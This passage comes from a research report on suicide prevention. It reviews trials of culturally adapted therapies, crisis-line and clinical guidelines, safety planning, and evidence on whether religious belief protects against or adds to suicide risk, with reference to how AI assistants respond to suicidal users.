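Patients in the comparison groups could use local services, which often offered little. Pakistani services don't routinely refer people who self-harm to psychiatric care. The researchers added regular assessments and a monthly phone call, which is why they call the care "enhanced". In the adolescent trial, the YCMAP group attended an average of 8.67 sessions and the comparison group 1.36.

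Both trials therefore show that an adapted therapy can help people who have recently been suicidal, but they don't show that it helped because it was adapted. The technique may have worked without the adaptation. In the Philadelphia trial, 24.1% of patients who received cognitive therapy repeated self-harm within 18 months, compared with 41.6% of those in usual care. An additive trial would have tested the effect of the adaptation by comparing CMAP with a plain Urdu translation of the original guide.

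The comparison groups also improved a great deal. Among adults who did not receive CMAP, the average score for suicidal thoughts fell from 10.1 to 1.9 over the year. Many would have recovered anyway, because they joined the trial at one of the worst moments of their lives. Husain and colleagues think the regular contact also helped. If they are right, a monthly call from someone who knows what happened may help a suicidal person a lot, whatever their worldview.

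Some adolescents also visited faith healers, with 141 visits in the comparison group and 92 in the YCMAP group. Having a therapist may have reduced these visits, but it didn't end them.

Smaller trials report much larger benefits, which are hard to believe. *Suicide prevention psychosocial interventions for youth in low- and middle-income countries* (Abid, Iqbal and colleagues, 2025) found only four eligible studies. Their effect sizes for suicidal thoughts ranged from 1.30 to 3.02, and none measured suicide attempts. The largest effect came from a study with 16 participants. Another of the four, an early CMAP trial with 221 patients, found an effect of 1.46 over six months. In the later trial with 901 patients, the groups differed by only about 0.4 standard deviations at six months.

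### Programmes for particular communities

Outside Pakistan, the evidence is more limited. The Nia Project is a group programme for suicidal, low-income African American women who have experienced abuse. It draws on their culture and aims to give them more control over their lives. According to *Indonesian Stakeholders’ Perspectives on Warning Signs and Beliefs about Suicide*, women who took part had less suicidal thinking and depression than women in standard care. As in Pakistan, this comparison can't separate the effect of the cultural content from that of the rest of the programme.

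The White Mountain Apache Tribe in Arizona has a system for reporting suicidal behaviour, and case managers visit the people reported and connect them to services. NNED's *Decreases in Suicide Deaths and Attempts* (2016) summarises research by the tribe and Johns Hopkins University that linked the system to fewer suicide deaths and attempts. The evidence is encouraging because it covers deaths, which few trials are large enough to study. But the research was not randomised, and prompt home visits might have helped even without any cultural content.

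Caring contacts are closer in form to what an AI assistant does. They are brief messages that express concern for someone after a suicidal crisis and ask for nothing in return. *Caring Texts*, a project page from IREACH, a research institute at Washington State University, describes them as one of only two interventions that have prevented deaths by suicide in a randomised trial. IREACH set out to compare adapted messages plus usual care with usual care alone in four Native communities. Its grant ended in April 2024, and the results don't appear to be published. In a similar trial, described in *Caring Text Messages for Suicide Prevention in Urban American Indian Youth*, American Indian adults aged 18 to 34 receive about 30 texts. Neither trial includes a group that receives unadapted messages.

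In New Zealand, researchers sent seven culturally tailored texts to people who had come to an emergency department after suicidal behaviour, then interviewed them. *Caring contact SMS text messages following suicidal behaviour* reports that the recipients felt cared for and that the use of Māori language helped. The interviews suggest such messages are welcome, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether they prevent further attempts.

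Richardson and Waters (2023), in *Indigenous Voices Against Suicide*, reviewed 15 qualitative studies from the United States. Indigenous participants generally had little preference for formal services, which include crisis hotlines, although young people who had used such services found them helpful. They were more likely to seek formal help when family, friends or elders were involved. An assistant therefore has reason to ask about a trusted relative or elder as well as give a crisis number. Richardson and Waters also warn against "pan-Indian" programmes that treat distinct peoples as one, so an assistant that knows only that a user is Native American would know little about what suits them.

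Many programmes barely adapt. *A scoping review of suicide prevention interventions for Latinx adults* (Martínez, Kloft and colleagues, 2025) found 34 relevant studies in the United States, of which only nine were specific to Latinx people. The most common adaptation was translation into Spanish. People who speak only Spanish need this, but it has little to do with their worldview.

### Suicide prevention for men

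Researchers have also tailored suicide prevention to men, who die by suicide two to four times as often as women and are less likely to seek help. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* (Shi, Sutori and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 interventions. Five randomised trials measured suicidal thoughts, and none found a significant effect.

That is weaker evidence against tailoring than it sounds. Two of the five interventions, a therapy for prisoners and a case management programme for men leaving psychiatric hospital, were offered to men but had no content designed for them. The case management trial had only 22 participants. The other three were a documentary, a website and a series of text messages to construction workers. Interventions this light might not reduce suicidal thoughts however well they were tailored, and few men in a general audience have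 such thoughts to begin with.

Tailoring may do more to get men to seek help. In one small trial, before a doctor's appointment, men used a tailored computer program that encouraged them to mention recent suicidal thoughts. Their odds of mentioning them were 5.9 times as high as in the comparison group, though the confidence interval was 1.6 to 21.9 and the researchers didn't report their main outcome. The documentary made men more willing to seek help, while a music video with a similar message did not. These results are mixed, but they fit the pattern in BA-M, the therapy for Muslims, where patients attended more sessions.

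All of this is tailored to a group rather than to an individual. Much of the material is based on the assumption that men value toughness and self-reliance, and it presents asking for help as a kind of strength. A man who already talks freely about his feelings would get the same message as one who never has. The review therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if an assistant responded to a belief the user had expressed.

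### Crisis lines for particular groups

The US suicide and crisis line, 988, has let callers choose specially trained counsellors for veterans, Spanish speakers and LGBTQ+ young people, according to The Texas Tribune. The LGBTQ+ option, known as "Press 3", shows that such services can easily be lost even when they are in demand. It had handled more than 1.5 million contacts when the government closed it in July 2025, according to Attitude's *Trump administration to restore LGBTQ+ youth suicide hotline service after axing it*. KFF's *As HHS Restores the LGBTQ 988 Suicide and Crisis Line Under Pressure* (2026) notes that use was still increasing when it closed.

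The argument over the closure resembles the one over whether AI assistants should adapt to users. SAMHSA (2025), the federal agency that oversees 988, said it had spent the money set aside for the service and that 988 would focus on "all help seekers". Congress later approved $33 million to reinstate services for LGBTQ+ youth. Representative Seth Moulton objected that 988 "is not a one-size-fits-all approach" and had been built with options for people at higher risk (CT Mirror, 2026).

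Press 3 returned on 30 September 2026 without the Trevor Project, which had helped launch it. It is unclear what transgender callers can expect from the restored service. When The Advocate asked the health department about this, officials cited "gender ideology extremism" (*Trump restores 988 LGBTQ+ youth crisis line*, 2026).

The 1.5 million contacts show that many young people wanted a specialised service, but not that it kept callers safer than a general counsellor would have, because nobody assigned callers at random. Researchers could compare the months before and after the closure, but the line's own records would miss anyone who stopped calling.

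Callers choose Press 3 themselves, so nobody has to guess their identity. An assistant can also leave the choice to the user by mentioning a specialised line alongside the general one. It needs current information to do this safely, because for more than 14 months a model trained on older data could have told a teenager to press 3 when the option no longer existed.

### From months of therapy to one conversation

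A person who completed CMAP spent about five hours with a therapist over three months. The therapists had regular supervision, and a researcher phoned every month. Most general-purpose assistants have one conversation, with no supervisor and no way to check on the user the next day. The earliest benefit measured in either Pakistani trial came at three months, so the trials can't show whether adapted wording helps someone get through the first night.

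The trials also excluded many people who will talk to an assistant. Both excluded people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and the adult trial excluded anyone who needed inpatient psychiatric treatment. Both recruited patients through health services after an episode. In the adolescent trial, 79% had told nobody about their thoughts or plans before the episode. An assistant may be the first to hear about such thoughts or plans, at an earlier and less predictable stage.

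Even a sound adaptation could do harm if an assistant compressed it into one reply. CMAP's therapists worked on family conflict for weeks before bringing the family in. An assistant that had learned only that family matters in Pakistan might tell a user to talk to their parents tonight, even though a fight with them had set off the crisis. It would first need to ask who the user feels safe talking to.

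The closest study to a trial of a single adapted crisis contact tests New Hope, a programme for Apache youth. *Employing a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial (SMART)* describes one visit of two to four hours, in which a trained Apache mental health worker teaches coping skills and helps the young person make a safety plan. They also watch a 20-minute video in which elders, speaking Apache, say that life is sacred and that suicide is not the Apache way. *Protocol for the economic evaluation of paraprofessional-led case management* gives a planned sample of 304 people aged 10 to 29 who had thought about or attempted suicide in the past 30 days. The trial compares New Hope with case management, with a programme led by elders, and with combinations of these, but not with an unadapted version of the same visit. Its main results don't appear to be published. Even if New Hope works,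 the same message might have less effect coming from a chatbot than from elders of the young person's own community.

A direct test would randomly assign users who had mentioned a belief to either a reply adapted to that belief or an equally warm reply that wasn't, with the same safety steps in both. Repeated self-harm would be difficult to use as the main outcome. If one adapted reply lowered the rate from 5.1% to 4.5%, half the reduction seen among adults in the CMAP trial, researchers would need about 20,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A smaller trial could measure whether users answered the question about suicide, contacted someone they trusted or felt less distressed the next day.

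## What do crisis-care guidelines fix, and what do they leave to the individual?

A trial of adapted replies would have to keep the safety steps the same for everyone. Crisis services have long had to decide what those steps are, and their guidelines largely agree on six. The worker asks directly about suicide, judges how immediate the danger is, helps make the person's surroundings safer, agrees on a safety plan with them, connects them to someone who can help, and follows up later. Much of the content of these steps comes from the person in crisis.

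In the United States, SAMHSA's *2025 National Guidelines for a Behavioral Health Coordinated System of Crisis Care* (2025) set out how a whole crisis system should work, from phone lines to places where people can stay. The 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) sets binding rules for the more than 200 centres that answer calls, texts and chats to 988. The US Departments of Veterans Affairs and Defense (VA/DoD) publish a clinical guideline, *Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk for Suicide* (2024), which Arnold (2025) summarises for family doctors in an article of the same title. In England, NICE guideline NG225 gives the health service clinical guidance on people who have harmed themselves. The World Health Organization's mhGAP guidance is for health workers without specialist training, mainly in poorer countries.

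| Guideline | What workers should do for everyone it covers | Culture and religion |
|---|---|---|
| SAMHSA | Be able to screen every crisis-line caller for suicide; offer safety plans to people in crisis and follow-up to anyone at risk | Culturally relevant services in the person's language; no religious discrimination; coordination with faith-based supports and traditional healers |
| 988 Lifeline | Ask about suicide in every conversation; do a full safety assessment if the person has had recent thoughts of it | Mainly in advice on community outreach |
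| NICE | Assess the needs and safety of everyone who has self-harmed | Cultural sensitivity; attention to the person's values; a professional of the same sex on request |
| VA/DoD | No recommendation for or against screening programmes | None in Arnold's summary |
| WHO mhGAP | Ask about self-harm when someone has a mental disorder, chronic pain or extreme distress | Communication that is sensitive to culture and language |

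Most of the advice on culture is general. For example, NICE wants staff to learn to respect the cultural contexts of people's lives but doesn't explain how this would change a conversation. Its recommendation to adapt information for people who may face discrimination came from the committee's own experience. The advice on safety steps is more specific, though the evidence behind it is also uneven.

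### Asking directly

A supplement to the 988 *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)* requires counsellors to ask everyone two questions: "Have you had any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today?" and "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?" They should ask within roughly the first five minutes of a call or the first five to seven messages of a chat, and they can change the wording if they get the same information. SAMHSA lists slightly different questions, which cover the past two months and any earlier attempt. Official guidance is therefore stricter about what counsellors must find out than about how they word the questions.

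The 988 Lifeline asks everyone about suicide partly because they have contacted a suicide prevention service. Someone who asks an AI assistant for help with a tax form has not done so. The 988 rule therefore gives little reason to question every user, but good reason to ask whenever a user shows signs of suicidal thinking, as the woman who said God had gone quiet did.

Belief can affect how someone answers questions about suicide. NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide*, which builds on the NICE guideline, warns that people may deny suicidal thoughts out of shame or fear. It advises practitioners to mention first that many people have such thoughts, and to avoid leading questions such as "You're not feeling suicidal, are you?" *Culturally contextualized suicide prevention for international students* (McKay and Meza, 2024) gives "excessive thinking" as an example of less stigmatising language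 for mental distress. A worker could begin with a phrase like that and then ask plainly about suicide. People whose religion condemns suicide may find it harder to raise the subject themselves, which is a reason to ask them with more care.

Asking people about suicide doesn't seem to give them suicidal thoughts, though many fear it will. Gould and colleagues (2005) randomly assigned 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State to a survey with or without questions about suicide, then surveyed them all again two days later. Of those who had seen the questions, 4.7% reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed 13 studies and found none in which asking significantly increased suicidal thoughts. Arnold reports that screening doesn't seem to increase suicidal behaviour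 either.

It is less clear that asking alone saves lives. The VA/DoD group found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening programmes, although one study suggested that a programme combining universal screening with other measures reduced attempts and deaths. One would expect this if the benefit depends on what the worker does with the answer.

### Judging how near the danger is

If someone says they have had recent thoughts of suicide, a 988 counsellor has to explore their desire to die, intent, capability, and "buffers" (whatever holds them back). The 988 Lifeline treats risk as imminent if the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future unless someone acts. A person who wants and intends to die, and is able to act on it soon, may meet this definition.

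Worldview is most obviously relevant to protective factors. NHS England lists religious beliefs as one example, along with relationships, meaningful work, hobbies and physical health. But the practitioner is supposed to find out which of these reduce the danger for each person. Recording that someone is religious isn't enough, because belonging to a faith doesn't necessarily protect them.

Culture can also affect the warning signs of suicide. In interviews and group discussions for *Indonesian Stakeholders’ Perspectives on Warning Signs and Beliefs about Suicide*, participants described signs that a standard checklist could miss. Some people had longed to meet a dead relative. One had asked to change his name, a Javanese custom in times of illness or misfortune. Others had seemed *bingung*, a word for confusion that participants also used for restlessness and wandering from home. Many of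 these accounts are recollections of people who had died, so they don't show how often others do the same things without being suicidal. These signs therefore justify asking a further question, but they are weak evidence that someone is in danger.

The guidelines disagree most sharply about what to do with such information. NICE tells staff not to use risk scales, or categories such as low, medium and high, to predict suicide or to decide who gets treatment. The VA/DoD guideline defines low, intermediate and high acute risk, according to a Commission for Case Manager Certification course description, *Clinical Practice Guidelines for Assessment and Management of Patients at Risk*. Arnold notes that clinicians are expected to sort patients by risk, although no tool does so reliably.

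NHS England supports the NICE position by noting that, of the 17 people who die by suicide each day in the UK, five are in contact with mental health services, and staff had rated four of those five as low or no risk at their last contact. A low rating is therefore poor reassurance, but the ratings could still contain some information. If staff put 95% of all patients in the low or no risk groups, the other 5% would account for a fifth of the deaths and would die at nearly five times the rate of the rest. A rating can pick out a group at higher risk and still miss most of the people who die, because there are so many more people in the other group.

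The Columbia scale, which the VA/DoD group considers the most useful tool, has the same problem. In the general population, a positive result multiplies the odds of later suicidality by more than ten. If the baseline chance of a suicide attempt over some period is one in 1,000, multiplying the odds by ten raises it only to about one in 100. The scale also predicts fewer than half of suicide deaths. Among people seeking emergency psychiatric care, a positive result may do little more than double the odds over the next week or month.

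There is less disagreement about checking immediate safety. NICE still expects staff to establish as soon as possible whether there is immediate concern about the person's safety, but it rejects labels that stay with a person or keep them out of treatment. NHS England adds that suicidal impulses can change within minutes, and that many people who act on them had no plan or intention shortly before. A judgement made at the start of a conversation can therefore be wrong by the end, so a worker should ask again if something changes.

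### Making the surroundings safer

Impulses can pass quickly, so making them harder to act on may help a great deal. NICE tells professionals to find out what the person used to harm themselves and to discuss removing it through collaboration or negotiation. The 988 Lifeline gives similar advice for calls from worried friends or relatives, who can remove access to dangerous means or stay with the person until a professional sees them.

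The best evidence for restricting access to lethal means comes from studies of whole populations. Zalsman and colleagues (2016) reviewed ten years of suicide prevention research and concluded that the evidence for restricting access had grown stronger. Population-wide restrictions work without persuading anyone, whereas a counsellor has to persuade one frightened person in one conversation. The population studies therefore support the aim of restricting access better than they support any particular way of talking about it.

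The step of putting dangerous items out of reach varies little with worldview, except in who helps. Some people may trust a brother to do it, but for others he may be the reason they are in crisis. An AI assistant can't remove anything itself, so it depends even more than a counsellor does on finding out who is nearby and safe to ask.

### The same plan for a churchgoer and an atheist

A safety plan is the clearest example of a fixed step with individual content. The psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed the version that many services use, and NHS England reproduces its six headings. Someone who goes to church every Sunday and an atheist might fill in the same blank plan with a counsellor and write different things under each heading.

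| Heading | The churchgoer's answers | The atheist's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Warning signs | I skip choir and say I have a cold. I start thinking God is punishing me. | I stop opening my post. I start thinking nothing I do matters. |
| Things I can do by myself | Read Psalm 121 aloud. Walk the dog. | Play the piano. Walk the dog. |
| People and places that take my mind off it | Choir practice. My neighbour's kitchen. | Chess club. The café at the library. |
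| People I can ask for help | My sister. Not my pastor, who would tell my husband. | My brother. He's a deacon, but he listens. |
| Professionals and services | The crisis line and my doctor. Please don't tell me that suicide is a sin. | The crisis line and my doctor. Please don't tell me to have faith. |
| Making my surroundings safer | My sister is looking after what I had thought of using. | My brother is looking after what I had thought of using. |

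Someone who knew only that the first person was a churchgoer and the second an atheist would probably have put the first person's pastor on her plan and would hardly have suggested a deacon for the second. The counsellor avoids both mistakes by asking each person the same open questions. One of the people with experience of suicidal crisis who advised NHS England makes the same request: find out who in my network could support me, and "please don't assume who this could be."

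Faith appears in several of the churchgoer's answers, and in one of them it is a warning sign. The answers under the last two headings hardly change. If she said she needed only prayer and wanted no crisis number, the counsellor could add prayer to the second row, but would still try to agree with her on a service she could contact and a way to make her home safer.

The most cited study of these plans, by Stanley and colleagues (2018), compared suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for US veterans. At five, staff made a safety plan with each patient and phoned at least twice after discharge, starting within 72 hours. The other four gave their usual care. Over six months, 3.03% of the 1,186 patients with plans and calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.29% of the 454 in usual care (odds ratio 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.95). That would mean one fewer patient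 with suicidal behaviour for about every 44 who got the plan and calls. Patients who got them also had about twice the odds of attending at least one mental health appointment.

These are good results for something so brief, but the researchers did not assign patients or hospitals at random. Every patient with a plan was also due check-in calls, so the study can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls. The confidence interval also almost includes 1, the value for no effect.

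The guidelines differ in how strongly they recommend plans. SAMHSA recommends that crisis and health professionals make them available to everyone who is in crisis or at high risk. NICE tells professionals only to "consider" one, its wording for a weaker recommendation. Both recommend that the person and the professional write the plan together. Writing it together matters with AI assistants because they can produce a complete and plausible plan in seconds. If a model filled a plan with psalms because the user mentioned church, the plan would have the right headings but contain the model's guesses about what helps her.

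### Connecting and following up

Crisis lines are the most common way to put someone in touch with another person quickly. SAMHSA cites research on Lifeline chats in 2017 and 2018, which found that people were significantly less distressed at the end of a chat than at the beginning. In a follow-up study, about two-thirds of suicidal users found the chat helpful, and nearly half said they felt less suicidal. The research had no comparison group, and only 13,130 of the 39,911 pre-chat surveys could be paired with a post-chat survey. People who left a chat in frustration were probably less likely to fill in the second survey.

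Gould and colleagues (2013) examined calls to 17 Lifeline centres that received Applied Suicide Intervention Skills Training in random order. Callers who spoke to a trained counsellor had 74% higher odds of seeming less suicidal by the end of the call, and 31% higher odds of seeming less depressed. Trained counsellors were more likely to explore callers' reasons for living and their mixed feelings about dying, and to include friends or family in a safety plan. The training seems to have made conversations more individual as well as safer, though the study can't show which of these changes helped.

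None of this shows that crisis lines prevent deaths. The VA/DoD group found insufficient evidence to recommend for or against them as a way to reduce suicidal thoughts, attempts or deaths. It would be very hard to test their effect in a trial where half the callers got no answer.

Giving someone a phone number often does not lead to further care. In one SAMHSA-funded study, only 22.5% of suicidal callers had been seen by the mental health service the line referred them to, and 43% had a return of suicidal thoughts, plans or attempts in the weeks after the call. SAMHSA also reports that people from racial and ethnic minorities in the US are 20% to 50% less likely than others to seek mental health care, and 40% to 80% more likely to leave it early. A referral that suits the person might lead more people to start care and stay in it, which is one reason SAMHSA wants crisis services to work with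 clergy and traditional healers. It wants clergy and healers to know about crisis services and trust them, but does not suggest that they replace those services.

Familiar contacts can also make things worse. McKay and Meza note that international students may prefer to rely on family networks, but their families may be far away or react badly when asked for help. Some students worry about their family's reputation, or fear that they will lose their visa if they disclose a mental health problem.

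The last step is to check on the person afterwards. SAMHSA wants services to offer this to everyone at risk of suicide, and NICE says it should happen within 48 hours of the assessment if there are still concerns about safety. In an evaluation of follow-up calls by six Lifeline centres, 79.6% of the 550 people interviewed said the calls had stopped them from attempting suicide. They said the calls gave them hope and made them feel cared about. But people can't know for certain what they would have done without a call, and those who disliked the calls may have been less willing to be interviewed.

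Randomised evidence on lighter forms of follow-up is mixed. According to Arnold, caring messages by text or post reduce suicide attempts after a hospital stay but may not help after an emergency department visit. The benefit may depend on how ill people were or what other care they received. If an assistant can't contact the user the next day, the nearest equivalent is to help them arrange for someone else to do it.

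### When the person refuses help

When a caller is in immediate danger, the 988 Lifeline requires counsellors to try the least invasive option first and to keep working with the caller, even if the caller refuses every suggestion. If the caller still can't or won't do anything to stay safe, or an attempt is already under way, the counsellor must send emergency services with or without consent. A supervisor reviews every such decision, ideally within 72 hours, and checks whether something less invasive could have worked.

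*The Problem With 988* (2024), a report from the peer-run crisis line Trans Lifeline, calls for an end to all interventions without consent. It draws on surveys and interviews with people who have sought help. In a paper on police involvement, the 988 Lifeline (2024) acknowledges that the police are of questionable value in preventing suicide and that involuntary hospitalisation has an impact of its own. It still defends intervention, arguing that people are usually ambivalent about dying until the very end and that someone who calls a suicide prevention line probably is too.

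The argument from ambivalence is strong for people who call, but it leaves out those who never call because they fear what will happen. NHS England says that fear of hospitalisation often prevents people from disclosing suicidal feelings. A policy of intervening could save some callers and deter other people from calling, and the people deterred are hard to count because they don't appear in any crisis line's records. The fear is also likely to be greater in some communities. SAMHSA notes that relying on the police in a crisis disproportionately affects people who already face racism.

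In a study of calls from third parties worried about someone at imminent risk, counsellors used something other than emergency services in 68.6% of cases, so even then they often have alternatives to intervening without consent. The *Imminent Risk Data White Paper* (2024) from Vibrant Emotional Health, which runs 988, argues that clearer definitions and reporting would make responses to imminent risk more consistent and predictable. NICE's committee found no evidence on how staff should handle consent after self-harm, so it relied on existing guidance and its own knowledge. SAMHSA asks services to be open about their policies on acting without consent, which would at least let people know what they are agreeing to when they call.

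### How clinicians ask about beliefs

The Cultural Formulation Interview, published in 2013 in the American diagnostic manual DSM-5, is a standard set of 16 questions that psychiatrists can use to learn how a patient sees their own situation. The clinician asks what troubles the patient most about the problem, why they think it is happening to them, and what their family or community thinks is causing it. Later questions cover what makes the problem better or worse, which parts of the patient's background or identity matter most to them, and what kinds of help they would find useful. The clinician doesn't need to know the patient's religion to begin, and the patient doesn't have to mention it. The answers form an explanatory model, the feature that Benish and colleagues linked to more successful cultural adaptations of therapy.

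A spiritual history is shorter and asks about belief directly. One widely used version is FICA, which the American doctor Christina Puchalski developed with colleagues in the 1990s. Its letters stand for faith, importance, community and address in care. A clinician might ask:

- Do you have spiritual beliefs, or something else that gives your life meaning?
- How important is that to you at the moment?
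- Do you belong to a community that supports you?
- Would you like me to take any of this into account in your care?

An atheist can answer all four questions. The second keeps the clinician from assuming that a patient who names a religion cares much about it, and the fourth lets a devout patient decline to discuss it.

The evidence for both tools mostly concerns whether people can use them and find them acceptable. Lewis-Fernández and colleagues (2017) tested the Cultural Formulation Interview with 318 patients and 75 clinicians in six countries, and both groups found it feasible and useful. Clinicians were less convinced than patients that it was practical, though they became more positive after their first interview. Borneman and colleagues (2010) tried FICA with 76 cancer patients and found that their answers agreed reasonably well with those they gave on a longer questionnaire about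 spirituality. No published trial appears to have tested whether either tool reduces suicidal thoughts or attempts.

Neither the Cultural Formulation Interview nor FICA is designed for the first minutes of a crisis. The interview's field trial excluded acutely suicidal people. The interview takes about 20 minutes, but a 988 counsellor should ask about suicide within the first five. Its sixteen questions about culture could also feel like an interrogation to someone who is barely coping. FICA is short enough to use early in a crisis, but its question about community could hurt someone whose congregation has just rejected them.

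A worker can still borrow a question or two once the immediate danger is clear. "What has kept you going until now?" works for anyone and lets the person mention God, a child or a pet. If the person has already brought up their faith, the worker can be more direct. The worker could ask the woman whose prayers had gone unanswered what that silence has been like for her, and whether she wants her faith to be part of tonight's plan. She might say her faith is the only thing holding her together, or that it makes her feel she deserves to die.

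## When do a person's beliefs protect them, and when do they add to the danger?

In most large studies, religious people die by suicide less often than non-religious people. The difference is much smaller among people who are already ill or suicidal, and some believers are in more danger because of their faith. The risk seems to depend more on whether a person thinks of God as caring or punishing, and whether their congregation accepts them, than on which religion they belong to.

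### Deaths, attempts and thoughts

Van den Brink, Roodnat and colleagues (2024), in *Religiosity, Spirituality, Meaning-Making, and Suicidality in Psychiatric Patients and Suicide Attempters*, combined 75 studies of 17,561 people who had a psychiatric diagnosis or had just attempted suicide. Across all the studies, they found almost no link between these people's religion, spirituality or sense of meaning and their suicidality (suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts). In the 21 studies they rated good or fair, the more religious or spiritual patients were somewhat less suicidal, with a correlation (*r*) of about −0.13. A correlation converts to an effect size like this:

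d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

The effect was small (−0.26). Faith and meaning accounted for about 1.7% of the variation in suicidality.

Even this link may not mean that faith protected anyone. Most of the studies measured belief and suicidality at the same time, and depression can weaken a person's faith. The better studies that followed patients over time also suggested a protective effect, but it was not statistically significant.

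The average also combines aspects of religion linked to less suicidality with aspects linked to more. The table gives van den Brink and colleagues' estimates for each aspect, with the weaker studies included. Negative numbers mean less suicidality.

| Aspect of belief | Correlation with suicidality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Religion is important to the person | −0.14 | −0.20 to −0.06 |
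| Sense of meaning or purpose | −0.14 | −0.34 to 0.05 |
| Moral objections to suicide | −0.11 | −0.22 to 0.00 |
| Attending services, involvement in a congregation | −0.02 | −0.08 to 0.03 |
| Belonging to a religion | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.20 |
| Religious struggle or an unresolved search for meaning | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

Patients who belonged to a religion were slightly more suicidal than those who didn't, while patients who said religion was important to them were slightly less so. You can therefore infer very little about a person's risk from "I'm Muslim" or "I'm Catholic."

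The link between religion and lower suicide risk is stronger for deaths. Van den Brink and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which religious people had 0.38 times the odds of dying by suicide, and 0.18 times in areas where most people shared a religion. They also cite a review concluding that belonging to a religion protects against suicide attempts but not necessarily against suicidal thoughts. Another meta-analysis, with more than eight million people, found lower rates of every outcome among religious people, including suicidal thoughts. If the review is right, some believers think about suicide as much as anyone else but are less likely to act on it. A person's devoutness would then be no reason for a helper to avoid asking about suicide.

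The pattern is similar in younger people. Kyriakopoulou, in *Clinical research updates*, summarises a review of 61 studies of people aged 10 to 25. About 67% of the studies found only protective links, 8% only harmful ones, 8% both and 16% neither. These percentages don't account for the size of the studies or the strength of the links, so they can't show how much protection there was.

The best evidence on deaths comes from cohort studies, in which researchers record people's habits and then follow them for years. *Association Between Religious Service Attendance and Lower Suicide Rates Among US Women* (VanderWeele, Li and colleagues, 2016) followed 89,708 nurses from 1996 to 2010. Women who attended services at least weekly died by suicide at about a sixth of the rate of those who never attended (hazard ratio 0.16, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.46). There were 7 suicides among 53,516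 weekly attenders and 18 among 21,644 women who never attended. The link looked much stronger for Catholics than for Protestants, but the Catholic figure depends on a single death among weekly attenders.

*Religious Service Attendance and Deaths Related to Drugs, Alcohol, and Suicide* (Chen, Koh and colleagues, 2020) covers a second group of nurses and a group of male health professionals. The hazard ratios for suicide with weekly attendance were 0.25 for the women and 0.52 for the men. The men's figure is the most precise of the three because it draws on 197 suicides, compared with 79 in the two groups of women combined. The true reduction in the suicide rate is therefore probably closer to half than to five-sixths, at least for men.

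### Who goes to services, and who stops going

Weekly attenders' wider social lives don't seem to explain the result. These nurses were more likely to be married and had more close friends, but the hazard ratio stayed at 0.16 when VanderWeele and colleagues adjusted for marriage, friends, relatives and membership of other groups. However, a count of friends doesn't measure how well a congregation looks after someone in trouble.

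The other problem is that people who are struggling may stop attending services. Suppose 1,000 people attend and 100 of them are depressed, with ten times the suicide risk of the rest. Suppose also that attending has no effect on anyone's risk. If half of the depressed people stop going but only a tenth of the others do, the suicide rate among those who remain will be 36% of the rate among those who left. A researcher who knew nothing about the depression would conclude that services prevent suicide.

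VanderWeele and colleagues tried to rule this out by leaving out women who were depressed at the start, and the result hardly changed. They also calculated how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain it. If RR is 1 divided by the hazard ratio, here 6.25, the formula is

RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

This gives 12, meaning that to explain the whole association, an unmeasured factor would have to make attendance 12 times as likely and suicide 12 times less likely, beyond everything the researchers had already measured. At the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect, a factor of 3.7 would be enough. The same formula gives 3.3 and 1.7 for the men in Chen and colleagues' study. Nobody had measured these men's depression beforehand, and it could plausibly account for a good part of their result.

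*Religion and the risk of suicide* (O'Reilly and Rosato, 2015), a much larger study, casts doubt on whether religious affiliation alone protects people. It followed 1.1 million people in Northern Ireland for almost nine years. Catholics, mainstream Protestants and people with no religion had about the same risk of suicide. Members of conservative churches such as the Baptists had a lower risk (hazard ratio 0.71 compared with Catholics), even though surveys showed that Catholics went to church more. O'Reilly and Rosato suggest that conservative Christians may drink less and take fewer risks. They didn't know which individuals attended services, so their results don't contradict the American ones.

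Differences in suicide rates between religions are hard to interpret. The Office for National Statistics' *Sociodemographic inequalities in suicides in England and Wales* (2023) covers 35 million people. Muslims had the lowest rates, with about 5 suicides per 100,000 among men, and most other religious groups also had lower rates than people with no religion. But the rate was about 27 among Buddhist men and 33 among men in the "Other" category, which includes Pagans and Spiritualists. Some of these people may have taken up a new religion because they were already unhappy. The statisticians couldn't check this because they had no data on mental health.

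This evidence would not justify telling a suicidal person to go to church. The nurses who went every week had chosen to go, and most were well. VanderWeele's team did not think doctors should prescribe attendance, according to PsyPost's *Religious service attendance associated with lower suicide risk among women* (2016).

### What seems to protect people

In 1983 the psychologist Marsha Linehan and colleagues published the Reasons for Living Inventory, a questionnaire that asks people why they would not kill themselves. The reasons fall into six groups: confidence that they can cope, responsibility to family, concern for their children, fear of suicide, fear of disapproval and moral objections. Only the moral objections include explicitly religious reasons, and they also include the simple belief that suicide is wrong.

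Malone and colleagues (2000) gave the questionnaire to 84 patients with major depression. Those who had never attempted suicide felt more responsible for their families, had more moral objections to suicide and were more confident of coping than those who had. Dervic and colleagues (2004) studied 371 depressed inpatients and found that those with no religion had made more attempts and had fewer moral objections. The nonreligious patients also had less contact with their families, which could explain part of the difference. Both teams asked about past attempts, and an attempt may change what someone believes about suicide.

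Belonging may also protect people, depending on the relationships. *Religion and Mental Health in Racial and Ethnic Minority Populations* cites research in which Black Americans who saw fellow church members more often, and felt closer to them, were less suicidal. In van den Brink and colleagues' analysis, by contrast, psychiatric patients who went to services were no less suicidal than those who didn't. Illness may keep some people at home even if their faith matters to them, or some may attend every week without anyone knowing how they feel.

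A sense of meaning may explain much of the benefit. When van den Brink and colleagues left out studies of meaning or purpose in life, the overall correlation shrank to −0.03 and was no longer significant. They ask whether meaning protects people only as part of a religion or also without one. The estimate for meaning on its own was too imprecise to be significant, although they call it significant in their discussion.

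### When faith adds to the danger

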